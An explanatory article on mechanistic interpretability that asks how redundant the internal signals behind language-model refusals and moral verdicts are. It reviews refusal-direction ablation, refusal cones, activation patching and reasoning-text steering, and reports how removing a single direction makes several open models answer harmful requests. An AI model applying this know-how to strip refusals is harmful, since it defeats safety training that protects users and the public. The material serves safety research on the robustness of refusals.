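# How redundant are the internal representations behind a language model's refusals and ethical judgments?

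## What redundancy means inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to answer most requests and refuse some, such as a request for help with fraud. The assistants also judge whether an act was wrong when a user asks. Refusals and ethical judgments both count here as value-laden decisions because they depend on what the assistant ought to help with or how a person ought to behave.

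Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for the internal signals that produce refusals and ethical judgments. The number of signals matters for safety because a single fault or deliberate edit can remove a refusal that depends on only one. If several signals are each enough to produce the refusal, it should survive the loss of some of them, as a twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. Engineers call this redundancy. It is easy to confuse with a weaker arrangement in which many parts contribute to a decision but losing any one of them makes it fail.

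### The parts of a model and the vector they share

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an early large model, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a picture of this process that many later studies use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream (some authors say "hidden state"). A layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result:

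stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. The neurons are in a second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a score for every possible next token and picks a likely one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

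This design allows redundancy, because heads work in parallel and two of them can add nearly the same thing. It also makes all the layers share a stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

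Researchers describe what the stream holds using directions, which are vectors in the same space. The further the stream extends along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding property is present. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as a text being in French. Models can hold more features than they have dimensions, because few features are active at once. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, illustrate this with five features packed into two neurons. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, but this overlap is not redundancy, because each feature still represents a different property.

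To pull features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, more of them than the activation has dimensions, and rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero. In SAE studies, "feature" means one entry in the SAE's dictionary. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, caution that a feature is a coordinate of an approximation, and that features don't capture whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Counting SAE features is therefore only an indirect way to count what the model uses.

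### How training produces refusals

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, which teaches it to continue documents of any kind. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example dialogues, some of which contain refusals. In a later stage, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the network to make the preferred kind more likely. These stages shape the model's answers without specifying how many internal signals should produce a refusal.

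Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared training stages of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed early. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity with their form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. Refusal in this model comes mostly from training after pretraining. The refusal direction's cosine similarity with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model was 0.155, above the 0.07 from a matched random comparison but still low.

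The geometry of models' internal representations suggests that judging a request immoral is not what makes a model refuse it. At the token just before the reply, the cosine between the refusal direction and the moral-verdict direction was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the two were nearly at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.32, a marginal separation. Right angles alone do not prove independence. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that a change along one direction can still alter another in later layers. But OLMo-3 was also tested causally. When Reblitz-Richardson removed its refusal direction, the model stopped refusing, and its moral judgment score differed by only 0.02. At least in OLMo-3, then, the number of signals behind refusals has to be measured separately from the number behind moral verdicts.

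### Three models that refuse alike

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score reaches 3, and three features respond to a harmful request. In Case A, each feature adds 4 to the score. In Case B, each adds 1.2. In Case C, the features add nothing directly, but they feed a further signal that adds 4 if at least one of them is active. The model refuses the harmful request in all three cases. Its behavior differs between them only when a researcher removes a feature or the further signal, or switches on a single feature during a harmless request that would otherwise score 0.

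| Intervention | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, refuses | 3.6, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Remove one feature | 8, refuses | 2.4, complies | 4, refuses |
| Remove two features | 4, refuses | 1.2, complies | 4, refuses |
| Remove all three features | 0, complies | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| Remove the shared signal | no such signal | no such signal | 0, complies |
| Switch on one feature, harmless request | 4, refuses | 1.2, complies | 4, refuses |

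The features in Case A are redundant because any one of them is enough for the decision, so losing one or even two does not change it. The decision in Case B is distributed, meaning that many parts contribute to it, but it is not redundant, because a single loss flips the answer. Case A is also distributed, since the term applies whether or not the remaining parts are enough when some are lost. In Case C the features can substitute for one another, but they all act through one signal. That signal is a bottleneck, and removing it ends the refusal no matter how many features feed into it.

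Real models can fall between Case A and Case B. If five features add 1 each, the refusal survives the loss of any two but not a third. Redundancy also depends on the request. A borderline request might activate the features of Case A at a quarter of their strength, so that each adds 1 and the total is exactly 3. Losing any feature would then flip the answer, as in Case B. Redundancy measured on blatantly harmful requests may therefore be absent on doubtful ones. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a shared cause of failure, such as a rewording that deactivates all three features at once.

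"Distributed" also has an older meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers largely gave up the idea that one neuron stands for one concept, in favour of representations in which a concept is spread over many neurons and a neuron serves several concepts. A model can still represent such a concept along a single direction, so knowing that a concept is distributed in this sense doesn't tell us whether it has backups.

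### What removing and adding parts can show

Ablation tests whether a decision needs a part by removing it, and steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce the decision by adding it. In Case A, each feature is sufficient but not necessary, and Case B is the reverse. A study that runs only one of these tests leaves either necessity or sufficiency unmeasured. Wollschläger and colleagues use both tests to define a refusal direction. Adding it must make refusal more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

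Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another, and it can perform either test depending on the direction of copying. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher saves one component's activity on the prompt "The Louvre is in" and pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. For refusal, the pair would be a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Pasting activity from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the refusal needs that component, and pasting the other way tests whether the component is enough to produce a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. When either of two components is enough, testing each alone for necessity detects neither, while testing for sufficiency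 detects both.

That blind spot is the main obstacle to counting backups. If Case A had a fourth feature that contributed nothing, removing it would leave the refusal in place, but so would removing one of the three that matter. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a feature is unimportant or backed up. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to a standard puzzle about causation in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so its breaking doesn't depend on either one individually.

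Measuring the score as well as the answer helps in Case A, where the score drops from 12 to 8 when a working feature is removed and stays at 12 when the idle one is. It doesn't help in Case C, because the shared signal writes 4 either way. Mueller thinks that causes in neural networks often add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated fully simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The blind spot may therefore be smaller in practice than in the puzzle, but it grows wherever the response levels off, because a second cause then adds little to the first.

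The direct remedy is to remove parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for such tests, has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Knowing some of the main parts in advance narrows the search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks that model's heads by importance and scores how well the ranking identifies eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is 0.60 when heads are removed one at a time from the intact model, and 0.94 when the main heads have already been removed.

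*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections between components by the same logic. An OR gate works as long as one input remains, an AND gate needs all its inputs, and in an ADDER each input contributes its own share. The labels depend on what we measure. Cases A and B are both ADDERs if we measure the score, but if we measure the answer, the threshold makes A an OR and B an AND.

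Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to supply the right person's name. They removed one or two inputs to the same component. Removing the second input made little further difference for AND gates but a large difference for ADDERs. Removing a single input to an OR gate did almost nothing, but this result nearly follows from their definition, since they classed as OR the connections that sufficiency tests find and necessity tests miss. The sources of the inputs are stronger evidence. OR gates received inputs almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of real backups, while AND gates typically received them from components with different functions.

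The scheme also exposes a bias in how researchers look for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. A search for the smallest set that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate, so it leaves out the backups. In Case A it would return a single feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that can together reveal the missing backups. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left running, and should be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, and should be 0. A single feature from Case A passes on faithfulness because it can sustain the refusal alone, but fails on completeness because the refusal continues without it.

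A researcher can also delete a circuit and then search for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, reports that such a search found no strong, compact backup. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because an intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this risk for patching, and it applies to steering too. A refusal forced this way may not use the same route as a normal one. Random controls give some protection. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. Adding the model's harmfulness direction made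 it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size.

### The count changes with the level and the stage

The number of parts in a decision depends on what one counts as a part. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. When they counted individual MLP neurons by their activity, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. When they instead used the outputs of the same MLP blocks, one step later in the computation, the circuits were about 100 times larger. The task is grammar, but a claim that refusal has one part or a thousand also means little until the unit is defined.

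Kompella and Mahajan found a similar gap between the effects of changing a whole layer's attention and changing individual heads. Attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B works against refusal, and halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Editing or removing the individual heads that seemed most responsible turned only 0 to 6% into refusals, compared with 3% with no intervention. Many heads may share the effect, so that no small group matters much, or the analysis may have picked the wrong heads. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the replies in the head experiment were cut off before they committed to an answer.

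How redundant moral verdicts appear also depends on the level of analysis. In the 14 models that Liga and colleagues examined, removing ten selected attention heads reduced the preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter, which makes the decision look distributed. Yet adding a single direction at the last token shifted the verdict in every model.

The stage of refusal also matters. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, shift towards refusing, and then produce the words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first two steps by comparing activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn,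 they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

Zhao and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so recognising harm required an agreeable word. Steering along the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Detecting harm and refusing therefore need separate backups, because extra ways of detecting harm don't help if the step from detection to refusal fails.

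In Sarvam-30B, wording the refusal is a further stage. The change in the stream that accompanies a refusal is nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction and grows towards the last layers. When Kompella and Mahajan pushed the stream along the harmfulness direction in a single pass, the effect faded before it reached the output. The push produced refusals only when they repeated it at every token of the reply. The stages also differ in how much they share across languages. Harmfulness has almost the same direction in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. The model's neurons are grouped into "experts", only a few of which are active for any one token. Of the ten experts most closely tied to harm in each language, English shares five to seven with each Indian language at that depth, and at most two in the last layer. This resembles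 Case C in reverse, with one shared detector and several separate writers, although the expert overlap is a correlation and the evidence on wording comes from a single model.

Every such model has a bottleneck in a loose sense, because anything that influences the first word of a reply must end up in the stream of the token before it. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that this token effectively uses 8.6 to 14.7 dimensions across four models, against more than 33 for ordinary content tokens in the three models compared. That is few for a vector with thousands of entries, but enough to hold several refusal signals at once, so the estimate does not show whether a single direction carries the decision.

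## Removing or adding a single refusal direction

The claim that refusal depends on one signal goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They first searched for the neurons and attention heads behind refusal, but found only a rough circuit that gave them little insight, so they looked for a signal that those components might share. In a blog post previewing the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate a single "should refuse" feature, and that the model writes a refusal once this feature is in the residual stream. This hypothesis is an example of Case C, with a bottleneck between detecting harm and answering.

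If the hypothesis is right, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions in 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024. The models have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families.

### Finding and removing the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply, and computed a difference of averages for each layer and token:

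r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gives many candidates per model, which they tested on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept only candidates that induced refusal when added and whose removal left replies to harmless instructions nearly unchanged, then chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may merely encode the word "I" that opens many refusals.

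Arditi and colleagues selected each model's direction because removing it reduced refusals and adding it caused them, so their result shows that at least one such direction exists in each model. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to extract the direction. Their averaging method also returns exactly one vector per layer and token, however many features separate the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

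The vector's meaning is also unclear. The harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones in content and in how the model responds, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". But in nine of the 13 models, the direction comes from the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues later found that activations at that token cluster by whether the model will refuse, so "refusal direction" is a reasonable name in those nine models.

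To remove the direction, let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. Each activation x then becomes:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction. Subtracting that multiple of r̂ from x removes x's component along r̂ and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token. To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r at every token, but only at the layer r came from.

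Removal therefore affects more of the model than addition does. If the direction carried one signal in the middle layers and another near the output, removing it everywhere would erase both, and the result would look like the loss of a single signal.

### Results in 13 models

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The refusal score was the share of replies that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score was the share that a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified as safe. When the researchers removed the direction from Llama-3 8B, its refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The safety score stayed higher partly because a reply can be harmless without containing a stock phrase. For example, with its direction removed, Llama-3 70B answered a request for proof that the Earth is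 flat by explaining that no such proof exists. Refusal also fell in the other models.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The effect varied in strength across models. When selecting the direction, the researchers measured the log-odds that a reply to a harmless instruction would begin like a refusal, where 0 is an even chance. With the direction added, the average was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B. The evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal is therefore much weaker for the larger model.

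Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 48.1 to 41.8.

However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered model called this "the eternal question" and offered possible motives for a cover-up. The direction thus seems to affect whether a model challenges a false premise as well as whether it refuses.

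In a further experiment, Llama-2 models still refused some harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction. These models come with a default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which tells them to avoid harmful and unethical content. The experiment used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set.

| Model, direction removed | Complied, with default system prompt | Complied, without it |
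|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt preserved most of its refusals after the direction was removed, as a backup would. The prompt's wording alone doesn't explain this, because giving the same prompt to Qwen 14B lowered compliance only from 84.3% to 78.0%. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 models may respond more strongly to system prompts. Whatever the explanation, the direction was not necessary for every refusal, even in the study that introduced it.

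### Why one direction need not be one feature

Removal and addition should both work under the bottleneck hypothesis, but they should also work under other arrangements. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and two features detect different kinds of harm, A and B. A requests add (4, 0), B requests add (0, 4), and harmless requests add nothing. With equal numbers of A and B requests, the harmful average is (2, 2), so r = (2, 2) and r̂ = (1, 1)/√2.

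The activation of a request of kind A has a component of 4/√2 along r̂, so removing that direction subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (2, −2). The effect on refusal depends on what the later layers do with the two numbers. If they add them, the result drops from 4 to 0, but if they take the larger one, it drops only to 2.

| Request | Intervention | Stream | Sum | Larger coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
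| Kind A | None | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Kind A | Remove r̂ | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| Kind B | Remove r̂ | (−2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | Add r | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Both kinds at once | None | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| Both kinds at once | Remove the first feature | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Both kinds at once | Remove r̂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model refuses when the result reaches some threshold between 0 and 4. A model that uses the sum passes both of Arditi's tests, because removal lowers the result to 0 and addition raises it to 4. A model that uses the larger coordinate always fails one of them. If its threshold is 2 or lower, it still refuses after removal, and if its threshold is higher, adding r doesn't make it refuse. Passing both tests is therefore evidence about how later layers read the signal. It doesn't show that there is only one feature, since the model that passes has two.

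The features can even be redundant. When a request is harmful in both ways, either feature alone gives a sum of 4, so the model still refuses if one is removed. Removing r̂ still ends the refusal, as removing the shared signal does in Case C, because it cancels both features' contributions to the sum.

The blog post gives more direct evidence about the number of features. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. In the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B, that direction separated harmful from harmless instructions. In the two-coordinate example, with as many harmless requests as harmful ones, the direction of greatest variation would instead be (1, −1), which separates kind A from kind B and puts harmless requests in between. Gemma 7B therefore doesn't seem to have two equally strong detectors at right angles. Smaller differences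 between kinds of harm could still exist, and the amount of variation along a direction doesn't show whether the model uses it.

In at least one small chat model, the number of SAE features needed to reconstruct the refusal direction depends on the text used to train the SAE. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs of equal size on the same layer of a Qwen chat model, one with web text and one with chat conversations. They then reconstructed the refusal direction from each SAE's features. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Removing that single feature also suppressed refusal slightly better than removing the original direction.

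### Many components that feed one signal

Earlier work on Llama-2 7B suggests that several components can produce the same refusal signal. Arditi reported that a set of attention heads was enough to induce refusal. The model still refused strongly after the researchers removed those heads or replaced their outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, so other pathways were evidently enough too. But when they subtracted the average refusal signal extracted from the same heads, the model complied. We would expect this if other components write much the same signal, because removing some heads leaves the other contributions in place, while subtracting the signal offsets them all.

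*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examines what produces the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2B. The study measured how small changes at layer 5 would alter the residual stream's projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, and used an SAE to identify the most influential features. It tested three harmless requests that the model normally answers: how to hug a person, how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and how to get a client to pay.

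The influential features concerned different harms in each case, including sexual content for the hug, infectious disease for the experiment and scams for the payment. Adding any one of these features made the model refuse. This supports the view that varied detectors feed a shared signal, although the study used only three hand-written prompts and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

It also did not test whether the features could still cause refusal with the direction removed. They could not if the direction were a strict bottleneck. Some information may have bypassed the direction, because adding the scam feature made the model explain that it would not help with scams, whereas adding the refusal direction itself produced a less specific refusal. The features thus influenced how the model worded its refusal as well as whether it refused.

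In their blog post, Arditi and colleagues say they do not fully understand how a model computes the refusal direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal. They also warn that their finding may not extend to larger models, proprietary models or models trained by other methods.

### Tests on later models

The central result has held up in several later tests. Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, described above, reproduced the effect of removing the direction in OLMo-3, a model from 2025. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal rates, strongly in Llama models and more moderately in Qwen models.

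In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether using more directions gives more control over refusal. They added or removed one, two, three or five directions at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, both from 2024. They counted an intervention as successful only if the reply changed as intended and remained coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction did nearly as well as five.

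That direction was not unique. Wang and colleagues extracted directions by three statistical methods, and distinct directions gave comparable control. All three methods worked in Qwen, and two worked in Llama. Wollschläger and colleagues had also found several effective directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions from different kinds of refusal act as one shared control. A summing model would behave this way when a researcher adds directions, since adding (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2) to a harmless request gives a total of 4 each time.

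When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, removing the direction for safety-trained refusal did little to stop the refusals. Five directions extracted specifically for general refusal did not work either. They were ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. The direction that safety-trained refusal depends on is therefore not necessary for every kind of refusal.

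The failure with five directions doesn't establish that general refusal needs more than five dimensions, because Wang and colleagues may have measured activations at the wrong moment. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of completed replies, after the model had already refused or agreed.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models and found that refusal had become harder to remove in some pairs but not in others.

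Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also hold a refusal in the reasoning text. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model from 2025, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered its activations away from refusal and separately varied the reasoning text it used.

| Activations | Reasoning text | Requests answered, of 100 |
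|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | 0 |
| Steered | Original | 39 |
| Normal | Written under steering | 48 |
| Steered | None | 70 |
| Steered | Written under steering | 94 |

With the original reasoning in place, steering failed to stop the refusal on 61 requests. Deleting the reasoning reduced the failures to 30, so the text was helping to sustain the refusal. Replacing the reasoning without steering the activations left 52 refusals intact. The reasoning text and the activations could therefore each sustain some refusals when the other had changed.

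The totals put a lower limit on this overlap. Changing only the activations or only the reasoning can account for at most 39 + 48 = 87 of the 94 requests answered when both changed. At least seven refusals must therefore have survived each change alone and failed only when both were made, which is redundancy in the strict sense. But seven is small given the noise in the scoring, since the automatic classifier that Yang and colleagues chose agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test replies.

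A single intervention can also disrupt both routes. When the model wrote its reasoning under steering, the steering changed both the activations and the text, and only six refusals remained. Written reasoning protected this model when that reasoning was fixed in advance, but in normal use a model writes its reasoning from the same activations that a fault or an edit would alter.

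## Searching for additional refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues' averaging method produces one direction per layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others automatically. Their search starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it to do better on three tests: adding the direction should cause refusals, removing it should stop them, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. These tests come from their definition of a refusal direction, which also requires refusal to become steadily more likely as researchers add more of the direction.

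The search covered seven chat models from 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Removing a single direction found by the search stopped refusals about as well as removing the mean-difference direction, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the searched direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 51.4, while removing the mean-difference direction lowered it to 47.8. So at least part of the mean-difference direction's effect on how models handle misconceptions is not needed for refusal.

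### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone, or a refusal cone in this case. It consists of all mixtures of N directions b₁ to b_N that are at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative

A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight could make one part of a mixture counteract another. The search adjusts the edges b₁ to b_N until both the edges and random mixtures of them pass the tests.

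To check the result, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The limit isn't sharp, because the weakest directions in a cone become less effective as the cone gains dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger residual stream has room for more directions at right angles to each other. The 14B model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5B model. But the extra room also makes it easier for a search to find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

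In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective when the cone had five dimensions. A further test on this model picked the most effective of several sampled directions for each request. Success rose with the cone's dimension up to four, then levelled off. With few attempts per request, trying different directions also worked better than removing one direction and sampling several replies. This advantage disappeared with many attempts, but it suggests that different directions affect partly different refusals.

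A five-dimensional cone is a sign of fragility, not of five backups, because a direction qualifies only if removing it alone stops refusals. The cone therefore shows that many different single edits can end a refusal. In Case A, where each of three features is enough for a refusal, removing one feature changes nothing, so none of the three would qualify.

A small cone can come from a single signal. Suppose harmful requests push the stream 4 units along one direction, and the model refuses if the stream extends at least 2.5 units that way. A direction at 45 degrees to the signal can then both suppress and trigger refusals. Removing it halves the signal to 2 units, so the model complies. Adding 4 units of it to a harmless request contributes 4/√2, or about 2.8, units to the signal, so the model refuses. The same is true of a direction at 45 degrees on the other side, and of every direction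 in between. The two outer directions are at right angles, so this one signal has a two-dimensional cone.

This explanation fails for larger cones, at least in such a simple model. If the signal runs through the middle of an N-dimensional cone, removing an edge removes 1/N of it, and adding an edge contributes 1/√N of it. With five dimensions, removal leaves 3.2 units and addition gives 1.8. The model would have to comply at 3.2 and refuse at 1.8, and no single threshold can produce both. The conflict begins at three dimensions. Larger cones therefore need either several signals or effects that build up from layer to layer. Such a build-up is possible because the researchers remove a direction at every layer but add it at only one.

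### Directions that leave each other unchanged

If two directions are orthogonal, removing one from an activation leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so a neuron that reads the first direction and writes along the second will write something different. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect when they searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean-difference direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

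They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activations unchanged in every layer under study. The researchers then searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the mean-difference direction and of all those already found.

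The researchers found several additional refusal directions. Removing any of them stopped more refusals than removing a random direction, but each new one stopped fewer than the last. The search may have become harder as the conditions accumulated, or the models may have only a few such directions. Results also varied so much between runs that the researchers trained several candidates each time and kept the best.

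If these directions carry different parts of the decision, removing several together should have a larger effect than removing one. In Gemma 2 2B, success rose with each additional direction removed. With four or more removed, it was higher than with the mean-difference direction removed, though the gains diminished after four. Removing several mean-difference directions taken from different layers brought no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal. The comparison supports this conclusion, but they report it for only one small model.

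However, the condition does not rule out a shared bottleneck. It covers only the first 90% of the layers, so the directions' effects could merge in the remaining layers. It also measures how strongly the model represents each direction, not what the later layers do with it. Two independent directions could both feed a third signal that nobody measured, as in Case C.

The same experiments also suggest that the independent directions are poor backups. When the researchers removed the mean-difference direction from Gemma 2 2B, the model's attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests it answered, was 78.6%. The independent directions are, by construction, still present at nearly full strength after that removal, but they evidently could not sustain most of the refusals. Gemma 2 2B therefore looks more like an uneven version of Case B, in which one large contribution and several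 small ones add up to a refusal, than like Case A.

### Does the search create what it finds?

Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target answers to search for every direction, and they generated the refusals and harmful answers among these by adding or removing the mean-difference direction. The search therefore favoured directions that reproduce the effects of the known one. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It could also make one mechanism look like several, if the directions just trigger the same opening words in different ways. Opening words do seem to matter for the geometry, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links training data whose refusals begin alike to nearly one-dimensional refusal.

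A deeper objection is that an intervention can open a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. The network copies its input into units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect and the input normally reaches the output only through unit 3.

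Makelov and colleagues copied activations from one input to another, and the same arithmetic applies to removing or adding a direction. Suppose the output is a refusal score and the input is 4 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The direction (1, 1, 0) mixes unit 1, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with unit 2, which never varies but would affect the output if it did.

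| Request | Intervention on (1, 1, 0) | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Harmful | Remove it | (2, −2, 4) | 0 |
| Harmless | None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless | Remove it | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless | Add twice its length | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |

This direction passes all three of the search's tests. Removing it cancels the effect of the real signal in unit 3 by giving unit 2 a value that no input ever produces, but leaves the signal itself unchanged. A researcher who knew only the test results would conclude that the network has two refusal mechanisms, when it has only one.

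Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using a name-completion task like Chen and colleagues'. They trained a direction in the neuron activations of one MLP block to change the model's answer. Copying activity along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although copying the whole block's activity slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

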